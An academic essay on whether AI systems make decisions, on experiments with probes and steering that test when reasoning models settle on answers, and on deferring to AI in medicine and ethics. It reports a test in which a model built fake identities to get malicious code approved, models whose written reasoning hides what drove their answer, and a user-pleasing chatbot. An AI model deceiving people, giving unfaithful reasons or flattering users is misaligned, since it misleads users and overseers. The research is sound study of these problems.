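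Keshet also denies that random sampling is choice. At each step a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, and a procedure selects one. If the model gives "release" a probability of 0.7 and "detain" 0.3, plain sampling will detain about three in ten defendants with identical files, though nothing distinguishes them from the other seven. Keshet is right that nobody should call this deliberation. But he also lists greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token and would release all ten. Randomness is therefore optional, and the case for choice, including List's, does not depend on it.

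### Testing the fourth premise

The argument depends most on the fourth premise, because someone could accept the first three and still think that a language model qualifies. Keshet supports this premise partly by saying that these models learn to predict text from examples and that sampling plays no part in training. But developers now also use reinforcement learning, in which a model samples answers or actions and training strengthens those that score well. Even for a model trained only to predict text, the training objective does not settle what the resulting internal states do, as Levinstein and Herrmann argue.

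Keshet also appeals to the philosopher John Searle, who argued that following rules for manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding, and to Stevan Harnad, who asked how symbols can have meaning if they connect only to other symbols. Some models also process images and sound, but Keshet replies that text still dominates in these models and that they often describe things that are not there. Such errors show that the models' connection to the world is unreliable, but an unreliable connection does not rule out beliefs, since a person with poor eyesight who keeps misreading road signs still has beliefs about them.

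The philosopher Grindrod offers another argument that a language model's words can have meaning, based on Ruth Millikan's theory that a word is about something when it does its job by means of a mapping onto the world. If a language model uses such a mapping to produce words, its words are about things. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) objects that this leaves open whether the model means anything by them, so Grindrod's argument cannot show that the model has mental states.

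Functionalists reject the contrast between a state's meaning and its role. They hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, regardless of what it is made of. On this view, an agent's state is an intention if it results from weighing the options, ends the deliberation and guides the later steps. Keshet answers that matching inputs and outputs would not make the states meaningful for the system itself. But functionalists care about how states interact inside a system, and these interactions can differ between systems with the same outputs.

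Keshet also answers that even a complex functional organisation would lack intrinsic meaning. A functionalist will object that this assumes what Keshet has to prove. Keshet allows that intrinsic intentionality may be physically realised, so he needs to explain what brains have that no transformer could. He says that transformers lack a point of view from which to endorse an output, but he gives no test for whether something has one. Functionalists have not proved that functional organisation is enough for intrinsic meaning either, so this part of the premise remains unsettled.

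The claim about commitment is easier to test. Keshet notes that a model may output in one conversation the claim that people ought to keep promises, and in another a justification for breaking them, with no capacity to reconcile the two. A functionalist can accept this as evidence that the model lacks intentions, because an intention has to constrain something later. The result could differ between a chatbot that starts each conversation afresh and an agent that keeps a plan over several days.

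Keshet's conclusion also concerns responsibility, and making a decision may require less than being responsible for it. In Coffman's example, a toddler decides between an apple and a banana, though nobody would hold her morally responsible for the choice.

### The people who set the objective

Some writers think that people make the decision earlier, when they build the system. A post in Communications of the ACM (2018) says that a program "implements decisions made elsewhere". On this view, saying that COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, decided that one offender was more dangerous than another means that the first scored higher on factors the company's staff had selected and weighted. Even in deep learning, the designers choose which inputs to match with which outputs.

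Daniel Stader argues that human judgement gives calculation its purpose. A cook can follow a recipe that calls for a dash of salt, but the programmer of a baking machine must specify how much salt to add, when and where. Those judgements are then fixed in the machine, whereas a cook can reconsider them when the dough looks wrong. In a bail system, someone has to choose an outcome, such as re-arrest, to represent "danger to the public", and choose which past cases the system is based on. Stader concludes that algorithms cannot replace human judgement, and that their users need to know which judgements went into them.

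This fits the points-based score well. The people who chose the cut-off of 5 decided how to treat everyone on either side of it. But they were setting a policy, and they may never have heard of a given defendant whom the computer releases. Nobody formed an intention about him in particular. His release follows from their policy, just as a fixed penalty follows from the law a legislature passed.

It fits an agent less well. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) denies that AI systems have agency, partly because their aims come from outside and any randomness in their output reflects a choice by developers. But the judge's aims also came from outside, from her upbringing and the law, and she still makes her own decisions. Designers also may not have chosen the means an agent uses. In *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, Fourie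 (2026) recounts a cyber-security test in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 model created fake identities and tried to get a software maintainer to approve malicious code. Fourie treats this as anecdotal evidence that a system can pursue goals nobody programmed. Setting the model's task was not the same as deciding to create the fake identities.

The philosopher Sven Nyholm, whom List quotes, prefers to describe such cases as collaborations in which people initiate, supervise and manage what the machine does. List replies that a system that acts only when prompted may still make choices while it is active, just as a hibernating animal is still an agent even though its agency is dormant.

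### What depends on the answer

A system can determine what happens to a defendant without making a decision in Mele's sense. Fourie distinguishes moral agency from legal agency, which is the ability of a legal person to create, alter or end rights and duties, whether or not it acts intentionally. A computer is not a legal person, but a legislature could pass a law under which its output counts as the court's order. That law would give the program the power to change the defendant's legal position as soon as it ran.

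The answer matters more for blame. If nobody formed an intention about the defendant and the system cannot be responsible, it may be hard to say who should answer for a wrongful detention. The answer also matters for trust. If Keshet is right, an AI agent cannot betray anyone, because it never committed itself to anything. List's view would not show that it could betray someone, since he separates choice from moral responsibility.

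There may be good reason to rely on a system whether or not it makes decisions. Suppose the score predicts re-arrest better than the judges do, and its cut-off reflects a ratio of D to F that the public accepts. Those are reasons to rely on the score even though it decides nothing, just as a doctor can rely on a thermometer that has no beliefs about fever. Deciding in Mele's sense would not by itself make an agent more reliable, because it might decide badly.

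A judge who doubts a recommendation based on the score can ask the people who set the cut-off to defend or change it. If nobody set an agent's threshold, the court would have to infer it from the agent's behaviour, for instance by giving the agent the same file many times with different risk figures and recording the figure at which it switches from release to detention.

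## Experiments on when a language model settles on an answer

An AI agent handling a bail case might write two pages about the defendant's record, his job and the local supervision programme, and then recommend release. Researchers call this text a chain of thought. Different reasoning in the text might have led to a different recommendation. But the model may also have been likely to recommend release as soon as it had processed the file, before it wrote any reasoning. The text can look the same in both cases, so researchers have to look inside the model or interrupt it as it writes to tell them apart.

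### Probes and steering

As a language model processes text, its state at each stage is a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a formula that predicts something from these numbers by multiplying each one by a weight, adding up the results and converting the total into a probability. To build one for the bail agent, researchers would record the agent's activations just before it starts writing about each of several hundred defendants, note whom it then recommends releasing, and fit the weights to those cases. If the probe then predicts the agent's recommendations for new defendants, the activations contain information about each recommendation before the agent starts writing.

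A probe can predict the agent's choice accurately before the agent has settled on it. For example, the probe may only detect that a defendant has no criminal record, which makes release likely. Researchers therefore also use steering, which tests whether altering the activations changes the choice. They subtract the average of the activations that precede detention from the average of those that precede release to get a direction, v. While the model runs, they add αv to its activations, where α sets the strength of the push. If this turns detentions into releases, and equally strong pushes in unrelated directions do not, then v affects the choice.

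### Choices that are readable before the reasoning

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, applied both methods to a model's choice between calling a software tool and replying without one. They mainly used Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, two small open models whose activations anyone can inspect. The models received descriptions of tools along with requests from two collections, When2Call and BFCL, which include cases where no tool fits.

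The researchers compared cases where the model went on to call a tool with cases where it did not. They drew random pairs, one case of each kind, and scored each probe by how often it gave the tool case the higher probability. Guessing would score 0.5. Before the models had written any reasoning, the probes scored above 0.9 for both models on both collections.

Steering changed the choice in 7 to 79 percent of cases, according to the paper's abstract. At the strongest setting, with reasoning on, the lowest rate was 11 percent, for steering GLM-Z1-9B away from calling tools on When2Call, and the highest was 79 percent, for steering the same model towards calling them on BFCL. Steering with a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task changed nothing, so the effect did not come merely from disturbing the model.

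In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool could only set the volume. Qwen3-4B normally replied that it could not play the song. Under steering, it wrote that setting the volume was the right action and set it to 100. Two other language models classified how steering had changed the responses. They agreed on 58 of the When2Call responses in which steering had made Qwen3-4B call a tool, and they put 53 of these in the category for invented facts, settings or user wishes.

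Information that can be read from the model before it reasons therefore influences the choice, but the reasoning may influence it too. The researchers kept steering while the model wrote, so steering could have affected the choice by changing the text. At the strongest setting, steering changed 26 to 62 percent of Qwen3-4B's choices when the model reasoned first, but only 18 to 29 percent when it replied directly. The difference would probably be smaller if the text only reported a choice the model had already made.

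How early probes can predict a model's answer also depends on whether the model needs to reason to reach it. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) gave five small models several kinds of yes-or-no question. On whether a social behaviour is acceptable, probes scored above 0.99 before the reasoning began, and reasoning made little difference to accuracy. On logical deduction, the probes scored only 0.69 to 0.88, and reasoning raised one model's accuracy from 65 to 90 percent.

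### Stopping a model partway

Researchers can also cut the reasoning off after each sentence and make the model answer immediately. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) did this with three larger open models on problems in mathematics, logic and science. They dropped every problem that a model could answer correctly without reasoning.

The commitment boundary is the sentence i with the largest rise in confidence, pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁, where pᵢ is the model's confidence in its current answer after sentence i. Every chain of thought has a largest rise, but in gpt-oss-20b it was typically 4.6 times the next largest. On average, the boundary came after 13 to 23 percent of the text in gemma-4-26B and after 43 to 68 percent in gpt-oss-20b, depending on the problems. After the boundary, the models often wrote as if they were rechecking the answer, but this had little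 effect on it.

The text before the boundary affected the model's answer. The researchers altered a fifth of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning about competition mathematics. The model kept its answer in 95 percent of runs when the altered numbers came after the boundary, and in 61 percent when they came before it and the model had to answer from that part alone. The comparison is somewhat uneven because in the first condition the model could still use the intact text before the boundary. Scalena and colleagues also caution that the later text may have other uses, such as helping the model with follow-up questions.

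*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also used forced answers. Qwen3-4B changed its answer at some point in only 32 percent of queries, and it wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. The 32 percent is an average over very different tasks. The paper's title fits tool choice, where the model changed its answer in 2 percent of cases, much better than numerical problems, where it changed its answer at least once in 81 percent.

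### Changes of preference in a maze

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, found much less sign of a choice made in advance. Their agent, which ran on gpt-oss-20b, had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small maze drawn in text. The researchers forced it to choose among the four directions at many points in its reasoning before each move. They defined the point of commitment as the earliest point after which the agent's preferred move stays the same.

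Over 1,276 decisions, the agent's preferred move changed six times on average before that point. The agent's eventual move had an average probability of 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 in the last quarter. Random guessing among four moves would give 0.25, so the agent had at most a weak preference when it started. In the median decision, 50.6 percent of the reasoning came after the agent committed. These results match the finding from work on forced answers that models write a lot after settling, but they give little support to the idea that models settle before they begin.

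The researchers then gave the model the maze from one decision and the opening part of its reasoning from another. The model gave an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that went with the reasoning, and less than 0.17 to the move it had originally made in that maze. Steering was far less effective here than in the tool experiments. It produced the intended move in 3.6 percent of cases, no better than steering in a random direction. But Okcu and colleagues altered only the last dozen or so tokens of reasoning before the forced answer, and they note that other edits might work.

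### Why the findings differ

Differences between models explain only part of this, because gpt-oss-20b behaves differently from task to task. In the experiments by Datta and colleagues, it kept the same choice of tool in 87 to 93 percent of cases, depending on how much reasoning they asked for. On numerical problems it changed its answer 13 or 14 times on average, but only two or three times when the researchers ignored answers that lasted just a few sentences. Okcu and colleagues counted every change, so some of the six they reported may also have been brief.

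A model can often pick a tool just by matching a request to a description, but a long calculation needs intermediate results. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) tested how much this difference matters by inserting an error into Gemma-2-9B's reasoning and letting it continue. The model ended with a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of runs on school mathematics, 22.3 percent on general knowledge and 40.9 percent on harder reasoning. The school problems received a different kind of error from the others, but the pattern held when easy and hard tasks received the same kind. Jia and Mu measured difficulty by how often the model gets a task right, so more tasks count as easy for a stronger model. These rates may therefore not hold for the most capable current systems, which none of these experiments tested.

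Scalena and colleagues found that the position of the boundary depended more on the model than on the task. However, they had already removed the problems that a model could solve without reasoning, and those are probably the ones where models settle on an answer earliest.

The studies also define commitment differently. Suppose the bail agent writes ten sentences and recommends release. If researchers had stopped it before it wrote anything, it would have had a 40 percent chance of recommending release. After each sentence in turn, that chance would have been 45, 55, 45, 52, 60, 62, 90, 93, 94 and 95 percent.

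| The agent commits when | Used by | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| its preferred answer stops changing | Okcu and colleagues; Datta and colleagues | 4 |
| its final answer has held for three sentences | Datta and colleagues, to filter out brief changes | 6 |
| its confidence rises most | Scalena and colleagues | 7 |

A probe trained to predict an agent's final recommendation might predict "release" before the agent writes its first sentence, even if the agent would say "detain" when forced to answer at that point. The probe forecasts the agent's final answer, while the forced answer shows its current one. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) draws a similar distinction between the chance that a model would be right if it stopped now and the chance that it will be right in the end. Even when the forecast is accurate, the agent may still need its reasoning to reach the answer, just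 as a good student still has to work through an equation that a teacher correctly predicts the student will solve.

### Preferences and intentions

In *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-4B simple questions, such as whether the sum of four numbers is even, and compared the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no" as it wrote. They define δ as the log probability of "yes" minus that of "no", and count the model as committed once δ is at least 2 in size, favours the eventual answer and does not later change sign. A δ of 2 means that "yes" is about 88 percent likely when those are the only two options. The model committed 17 to 31 tokens before its answer appeared, depending on the version of the task, and sometimes committed to a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a stable preference among particular words, which they distinguish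 from a belief.

An intention, unlike a mere preference, constrains later deliberation, and the maze experiments roughly test whether the agent's choice of move does this. When Okcu and colleagues added a neutral sentence to the agent's reasoning, its preferred move changed in only 9.6 percent of cases, which suggests some stability. When they added a sentence saying that its second-favourite move was correct, the agent switched to that move in 62.5 percent of cases, even when its eventual choice already had a probability of at least 95 percent. A person who had settled on a route would not usually abandon it because of one unsupported assertion, but she might if she mistook the assertion for her own conclusion. The agent may have made that mistake, because the sentence appeared in its own reasoning.

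In Holton's terms, a model that settles on the answer to a mathematics problem has at most decided *that* something is true, whereas calling a tool or moving through a maze is closer to deciding *to* do something. Even for these actions, Okcu and colleagues warn against taking words such as "preference" and "commitment" as evidence of intentionality. A functionalist would also want to see the stable preference guide the agent's later steps, but most of these experiments stop at a single answer or move.

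### Stated reasons as grounds for deference

The experiments weaken the case for treating a chain of thought as an explanation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that a faithful explanation must list steps that affected the answer and leave out nothing important. They review tests in which researchers added an answer to the question as a hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 percent, although the models often gave a different answer without it. Both models are old, and Barez and colleagues note the criticism that such tests can overstate the problem. Yet they found that the main claims of 14 out of 35 recent papers on medical AI depended on the chain of thought being a true account of how the model reached its answer.

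Reasoning can look careful and still miss the fact that decides the question. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, told Qwen3-8B that a user wanted to wash his car at a car wash 100 metres away, and asked whether he should walk or drive. He has to drive because the car must be at the car wash. The model recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs, and in at least 85 percent of sampled runs even when it had room to reason at length. In one run it weighed walking speed, weather and effort without working out how the car would get there. This is one question put to one small model, so it shows only that the failure can happen.

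People also rationalise, and Nisbett and Wilson's experiment with identical objects may be an example. A judge may decide by intuition and write her reasons afterwards. An agent's unfaithful reasons are therefore not enough on their own to justify preferring the judge, though unfaithful reasons from either are a problem for a court that owes a defendant an explanation.

The judge can still assess the agent's reasons as arguments. If the agent writes that the supervision programme has a free place, she can call to check. But if the argument convinces her, she is following her own judgment rather than deferring. If she remains unconvinced, a thoughtful text is a weak reason to defer, because the agent might have written an equally thoughtful one for detention. A record of accurate predictions would better support deferring on the facts, since its value does not depend on how the agent explains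 those predictions.

A court can also test a reason the agent gives. If the agent writes that it recommended release because the defendant has a job, the court can delete the job from the file and rerun the agent several times. If the agent still recommends release, the job was not necessary for the recommendation.

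## The argument for deferring to a more reliable judge

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed the main argument for deferring to a source with a better record than one's own. His subject was political authority, and the philosopher Linda Zagzebski applied the argument to belief. They hold that a person who knows a source is right more often than she is should let its verdict replace her own. Their critics think she should weigh the verdict together with everything else she knows.

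### The track-record argument

Suppose a clinician is right 80 percent of the time about whether patients have a certain disease, and an AI system is right 95 percent of the time. Assume that half the patients have the disease, that each judge is equally accurate with sick and healthy patients, and that their errors are independent. The AI is then right and the clinician wrong in 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19 of cases, while the reverse happens in 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04. When they disagree, the AI is right with probability 0.19/(0.19 + 0.04), or about 83 percent.

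Among 1,000 patients, the clinician and the AI will disagree about roughly 230. If the clinician always adopts the AI's verdict, she will be right about 950 patients. If she sticks with her own view in a random half of the disagreements, she will be right about only 875. *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (Lackey 2018) quotes at length a passage in which Raz made this point without numbers. He argued that someone who gives an authority's view extra weight but still sometimes prefers her own will match the authority's error rate only where she follows it, so she can reach the authority's level only by letting its judgment replace hers altogether. He assumed that she had no other relevant information.

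Zagzebski also appeals to experiments in which subjects predict whether a green or a red light will flash. If green flashes 75 percent of the time, rats always choose green and are right 75 percent of the time. People try to predict the red flashes too, and choose green on about 75 percent of trials. If their guesses are unrelated to the actual sequence, this lowers their accuracy to 62.5 percent (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

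### Replacing one's reasons or adding to them

In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, Zagzebski (2014) defines preemption as letting an authority's belief replace one's other reasons on a question instead of adding it to them. Her example is a driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it. The driver still knows that she is in a hurry and that a ticket would be expensive, but she does not weigh these facts. On the total evidence view, an authority's verdict is one more piece of evidence, perhaps a very strong one. Lackey defends this view and compares experts to the witnesses who advise a jury.

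On both views, the clinician should side with the AI when they disagree, but the views can differ on how confident she should be. If she sets her own opinion aside, she will be 95 percent confident, because the AI is right that often. If she counts her opinion as evidence, she will be 83 percent confident, which is the correct figure when they disagree. So if a treatment is worth its side effects only when the chance of disease exceeds 90 percent, she should treat at 95 percent confidence but not at 83. The AI's track record is therefore a good reason to adopt its verdict, but she should still count her own opinion when deciding how confident to be.

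Lackey argues that the clinician could match the AI's record without preemption, by weighing its verdict against her own reasons and finding each time that it outweighs them. She could do better by following the AI except when she knows it is wrong. A defender of preemption can answer that this exception helps only if she can recognise the AI's errors. The AI is wrong in about 40 of the 230 disagreements. If she overrules it in 30 cases, her total rises from 950 to 960 if she is right in 20 of them, but falls to 940 if she is right in only 10.

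The two sides also disagree about absurd advice. Zagzebski imagines a physician who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour. She thinks the patient may conclude that the physician is no longer an authority without giving up preemption. Lackey replies that the patient can recognise the advice as absurd only by comparing it with what she already knows about pills, which is a way of weighing evidence. Lackey's reply is persuasive, because a patient who ignored her own knowledge would have no grounds for rejecting the physician's authority.

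The philosopher Arnon Keren raised a different objection. An investor must either sell her shares or keep them, but someone forming a belief can also suspend judgment, which may help her avoid errors when she disagrees with an expert. Zagzebski answers that the expert can suspend judgment too, and that the layperson does best to follow the expert then as well. Suspending judgment is also less useful when someone has to act. The clinician can order another test, but if the patient needs treatment tonight, she has to choose between two courses, as the investor does.

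### Whether an AI system can be an authority

Under the definition in *Epistemic Authority* (Jäger 2022), an epistemic authority is in a substantially better position than the person who consults it. A source that is right 80 percent of the time is therefore not normally an authority for someone who is right 78 percent of the time. If their errors were independent, the source would be right in only 53 percent of their disagreements.

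Some philosophers also require an authority to have beliefs and to be able to communicate its reasons, which would exclude many AI systems. Rico Hauswald instead treats authority as the function of being better placed to provide reliable knowledge, and argues that AI systems can perform it. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, agrees that some can. He points out that machine-learning models can find patterns in data that no human could, which puts their users in much the same position as laypeople consulting an expert. Zagzebski had already accepted that a satellite navigation system can be an authority, though she thinks trust between people makes human authority stronger.

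Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, rejects Hauswald's proposal for language models, partly because something that cannot take responsibility cannot be an authority. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, deny that high accuracy gives an AI system genuine expertise, and oppose the idea that it could oblige people to rely on the system's predictions. The track-record argument depends only on how often the clinician and the AI are each right, so she could accept both claims and still improve her diagnoses by following the AI, though she could not expect it to answer for a mistake.

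### Lange's objections and his alternative

Lange nevertheless rejects preemption for AI systems, because he thinks three familiar objections to it are stronger when the authority is an AI. One is that authorities do not know everything, so a user may have good reasons that the authority never considered. Jäger retells a story by the philosopher Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot carefully planned a flight at 9,500 feet. His instructor called the plan nonsense, told him to fly a different route at 5,500 feet and took off without explaining. Bocheński could not tell whether the instructor had considered his reasons. Lange thinks an AI's opacity and impressive record make it even easier for users to assume that it has taken their reasons into account.

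Lange also borrows an objection from Lackey: preemption can trap people in communities with bad authorities, because they stop using the evidence that would expose those authorities. He adds that AI systems can shape what people read and believe without people noticing, and do not show the hesitation or inconsistency that might reveal a human expert's mistake. This applies better to systems that select news or videos than to a diagnostic tool. Lange also overstates the lack of warning signs, since a classifier can output a probability close to 50 percent and a language model can contradict itself.

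The remaining objection is that a user who replaces her own judgment with the system's no longer bases her belief on her own reasons. A human expert can often give her better reasons, but an opaque system gives only a verdict. A doctor who defers to it may end up with a correct diagnosis that she cannot explain. This loss of understanding does not make the diagnosis less likely to be right.

Lange proposes a total evidence view, on which the AI's output contributes to the user's reasons without replacing them. She should normally defer to a system with an established advantage, but she should withhold or reconsider her deference in any of four conditions:

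1. **Domain mismatch:** the question lies outside the domain in which testing has validated the system.
2. **Evidence of unreliability:** the system shows systematic bias or recurring errors.
3. **Conflicting authority:** a comparably reliable human or AI system disagrees.
4. **Novel evidence:** the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

When none of these conditions holds, the user defers, so in routine cases Lange's rule leads to the same decision as preemption. Unlike preemption, it requires her to keep thinking about the case so that she notices when a condition applies. Lange expects this to help doctors keep their skills, but only studies of doctors at work could show whether it does.

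### How much evidence it takes to overrule the AI

Suppose the AI reports disease and the clinician thinks the patient is healthy. The AI's report is 0.95/0.05 = 19 times as likely for a sick patient as for a healthy one, a ratio called the report's likelihood ratio. The clinician's judgment is 0.80/0.20 = 4 times as likely for a healthy patient as for a sick one. Since half of all patients are sick, the odds of disease are 19/4, or 4.75 to 1, which is a probability of 83 percent, as before.

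Now a blood test that the AI did not have comes back negative. If the clinician had formed no opinion, the negative result would reverse the AI's verdict only if it were more than 19 times as likely for a healthy patient as for a sick one. If her own judgment already counts against disease, her judgment and the test together must exceed that threshold, so the test's ratio only has to exceed 4.75. This assumes that she formed her judgment without the test, since otherwise she would count the test twice.

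The same method explains Lange's condition about conflicting authorities. If a second AI with the same accuracy and independent errors reports that the patient is healthy, the two reports cancel out. The clinician is then left with her own judgment, which has an 80 percent probability of being right.

In practice, the clinician's and the AI's errors are often correlated. A blurred scan can mislead both, and an AI that learned from doctors' diagnoses may repeat their mistakes. Correlation changes how often only one of them is right, but it does not reverse the result. No matter how much the errors overlap, the share of cases where only the AI is right is larger than the share where only the clinician is right by 0.95 − 0.80 = 0.15.

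| How the errors overlap | AI is right when they disagree | Both are right when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| The clinician is right whenever the AI is wrong | 80% | 100% |
| The errors are independent | 83% | 99% |
| The clinician is wrong whenever the AI is wrong | 100% | 94% |

The more the clinician's errors overlap with the AI's, the stronger the case for following the AI when they disagree, and the less reassuring it is when they agree. The same is true of two AIs trained on the same data, so the second's agreement with the first may add almost no evidence.

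The rarity of the disease matters much more. Suppose only 1 percent of patients have it, and the AI still correctly classifies 95 percent of sick patients and 95 percent of healthy ones. Among 10,000 patients, it will report disease in 95 of the 100 who are sick and in 495 of the 9,900 who are healthy. Only 95 of the 590 positive reports, or about 16 percent, are correct. Even if the clinician independently agrees, the chance of disease is only 43 percent.

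The AI is still more accurate than the clinician, but someone who declared every patient healthy would be right 99 percent of the time and beat them both. The disease's prevalence is the kind of further information that Raz assumed was absent. The clinician therefore needs to know whether the AI's output already reflects it. If it doesn't, she should adjust for prevalence herself, but if it does, adjusting again would count the same fact twice.

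### The broken leg

In the 1950s, the psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example of a justified override. A formula predicts from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should predict that he will stay at home.

Suppose a formula that doesn't include injuries or tiredness gives a 90 percent chance that a man will go out tonight, or odds of 9 to 1. A newly broken leg is far more than nine times as likely on a night when he stays home as on a night when he goes out, so learning that he has one reverses the prediction. Looking tired also counts against the prediction, but if he looks tired twice as often before nights at home, the odds fall only to 4.5 to 1, and he will still probably go out.

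People see exceptions to a formula too often, partly because nearly every case includes something the formula leaves out. A patient may have an unusual job, a worried relative or an odd way of describing her pain. These details are vivid, and the clinician can usually imagine how one of them might matter. But she rarely knows how much more common that detail is among healthy patients than among sick ones, which she would need to know to weigh it correctly.

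Her reasoning may also feel as sound when she is wrong as when she is right. She has some reason for her verdict in each of the 230 disagreements, and she is mistaken in 190 of them. If nothing distinguishes the other 40, she is like the people who tried to guess when the red light would flash. Some apparent broken legs are already reflected in the data. A formula with no entry for tiredness may include the hours a man worked that week, so an observer who corrects for his tiredness would be counting much of the same information twice.

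### Applying the conditions without seeing inside the system

Lange's four conditions require information that the clinician may not have, but none of them requires her to understand how the AI reaches a verdict from a scan.

To check for novel evidence, she mainly needs a list of the system's inputs. If the AI received only the scan, it could not have used yesterday's blood test directly. The check is harder with a language model given the whole file, because the model may have given some fact in it little or no weight. Lange suggests giving the system the missing reason and asking for a new assessment. A changed answer is only weak evidence that the reason matters, since a language model may also change its answer in response to an unsupported assertion, as the agent in the maze experiments often did.

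A clinician can easily recognise a domain mismatch if the maker states which patients and scanners its tests covered. For example, she can see that a system tested only on adults is unproven for a six-year-old. But she might not notice that her hospital's new scanner produces slightly different images, and the AI's verdict may not show that this has made the AI less accurate.

Evidence of unreliability is the hardest for one person to gather. Suppose an update lowers the AI's accuracy from 95 to 90 percent. Over 100 of a clinician's patients, the expected number of errors rises from five to ten. But by chance the updated version would make seven errors or fewer about a fifth of the time, and the original would make seven or more almost a quarter of the time. The clinician must also find out which diagnoses were wrong, which may take years. A hospital that pools thousands of cases can detect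 such a change much sooner.

The clinician can easily notice a conflicting verdict, but also has to know that its source is comparably reliable. Jäger describes checks that a layperson can make, such as looking for logical mistakes, disagreement among other authorities, and implications that another discipline has shown to be false. He points out that a bad authority may pass all of them. These checks also work better on a written argument than on a score.

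The clinician can therefore apply the conditions if a hospital or regulator publishes the system's inputs, the population it was tested on and an up-to-date record of its errors. Without this information, she may see no reason to withhold deference only because she has no way to find one. Lange concludes that few current systems qualify as authorities, because a system needs sustained accuracy, continuing checks and a way for users to detect trouble. He thinks narrow medical-imaging systems that have gone through rigorous clinical validation come closest.

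### A source prepared to serve the user's goal

Jäger's fullest definition also requires an authority to be "able, and prepared" to help the user achieve her own epistemic goals. A human expert can fail this test by lying, or by declining to explain something to a beginner. An AI system may not be willing or unwilling to do anything, so it is better to apply the requirement to what its makers designed it to do and what its operators use it for.

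Suppose an insurer supplies the clinician's AI and, because treatment is expensive, has set it to report disease only when the estimated chance exceeds 90 percent. The clinician wants to know about every patient whose chance exceeds 20 percent. The system's estimates may be excellent, but she would be wrong to send a patient home because it reports "no disease." She could solve the problem by getting the estimate itself and applying her own threshold. A chatbot whose developer tuned it to please users poses a similar problem, because it may endorse whatever diagnosis she suggests, and its agreement would then be weak evidence that she was right.

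The user may also want something other than a correct answer. Jäger argues that teachers often want pupils to understand where their own reasoning goes wrong, which pupils cannot do if they just replace their reasons with the teacher's conclusion. A medical student learning to interpret scans may gain little from an accurate verdict without an explanation, though the same verdict could be what an emergency doctor needs.

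A user who has to decide what to do needs more than an accurate prediction, as the judge did in the bail example. Ganapini (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, summarises an argument by Juan Manuel Durán and Karin Jongsma that a reliable process can justify a doctor in believing an opaque system's results. They argue that the results should still rarely be her only reason for a treatment, because she also has to consider the patient's circumstances and what is at stake.

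## Moral questions and choices with no best option

A language model that helps a clinician with a diagnosis can also advise her on whether to keep treating a dying patient who can no longer speak for himself. She may know everything relevant about his condition and still be unsure what she ought to do. Philosophers call deferring to someone else's answer in such a case pure moral deference. Many find it troubling even when the adviser is a wise friend, though they see nothing wrong with deferring to a doctor about a diagnosis.

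### Taking a moral verdict on another's word

In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Alison Hills describes Eleanor, who enjoys meat but has begun to wonder whether eating it is wrong. Eleanor asks a friend she knows to be reliable and accepts the friend's answer that it is wrong, without thinking it through herself. Hills grants that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong. But Eleanor lacks moral understanding, the ability to explain why something is wrong and to apply the explanation to new cases. If someone asks her about leather shoes, she will have to go back to her friend. Hills thinks this matters because acting well means doing the right thing for the reasons that make it right, and Eleanor's only reason is that her friend said so.

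Sarah McGrath, who coined the phrase "pure moral deference", also thinks that a person who defers may do the right thing without seeing why it is right. She has pointed out that choosing an adviser is difficult too. Anyone can check a forecaster's predictions against the next day's weather, but to check a moral adviser's record, the clinician would have to use her own moral judgment, which she doubts.

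David Enoch defends deferring to others on moral questions in "A Defense of Moral Deference" (2014). Suppose the clinician would make the right choice for 70 of 100 dying patients, and she knows that a colleague would do so for 90. If she decides for herself, she will wrong 20 more patients. She may gain moral understanding, but Enoch argues that she has no right to risk the patients' interests for it. He agrees that it would be better if she did not need the advice.

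Hills and Enoch can both be right. Eleanor misses something valuable by settling the question the way she does, but avoiding serious wrongs to other people can matter more. Hills also does not object to a clinician asking for advice, provided that the clinician examines the reasons and makes up her own mind.

If the adviser is a language model, the clinician can still ask for its reasons and learn from them. Enoch's argument also applies, but only if she has reason to think the model is right more often than she is. She may have watched her colleague treat patients for years, whereas she knows the model only through its answers. But researchers can ask a model the same question a thousand times in different words, which a colleague would not tolerate.

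### How consistent models' moral verdicts are

*Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct with a representative sample of 285 Americans. Both groups answered 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to blow the whistle on unethical practices, and 9 problems that set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought. The models were more altruistic than the participants. In the dilemmas, they also showed a stronger omission bias than the participants did, meaning they more often recommended doing nothing even when acting would have helped more people.

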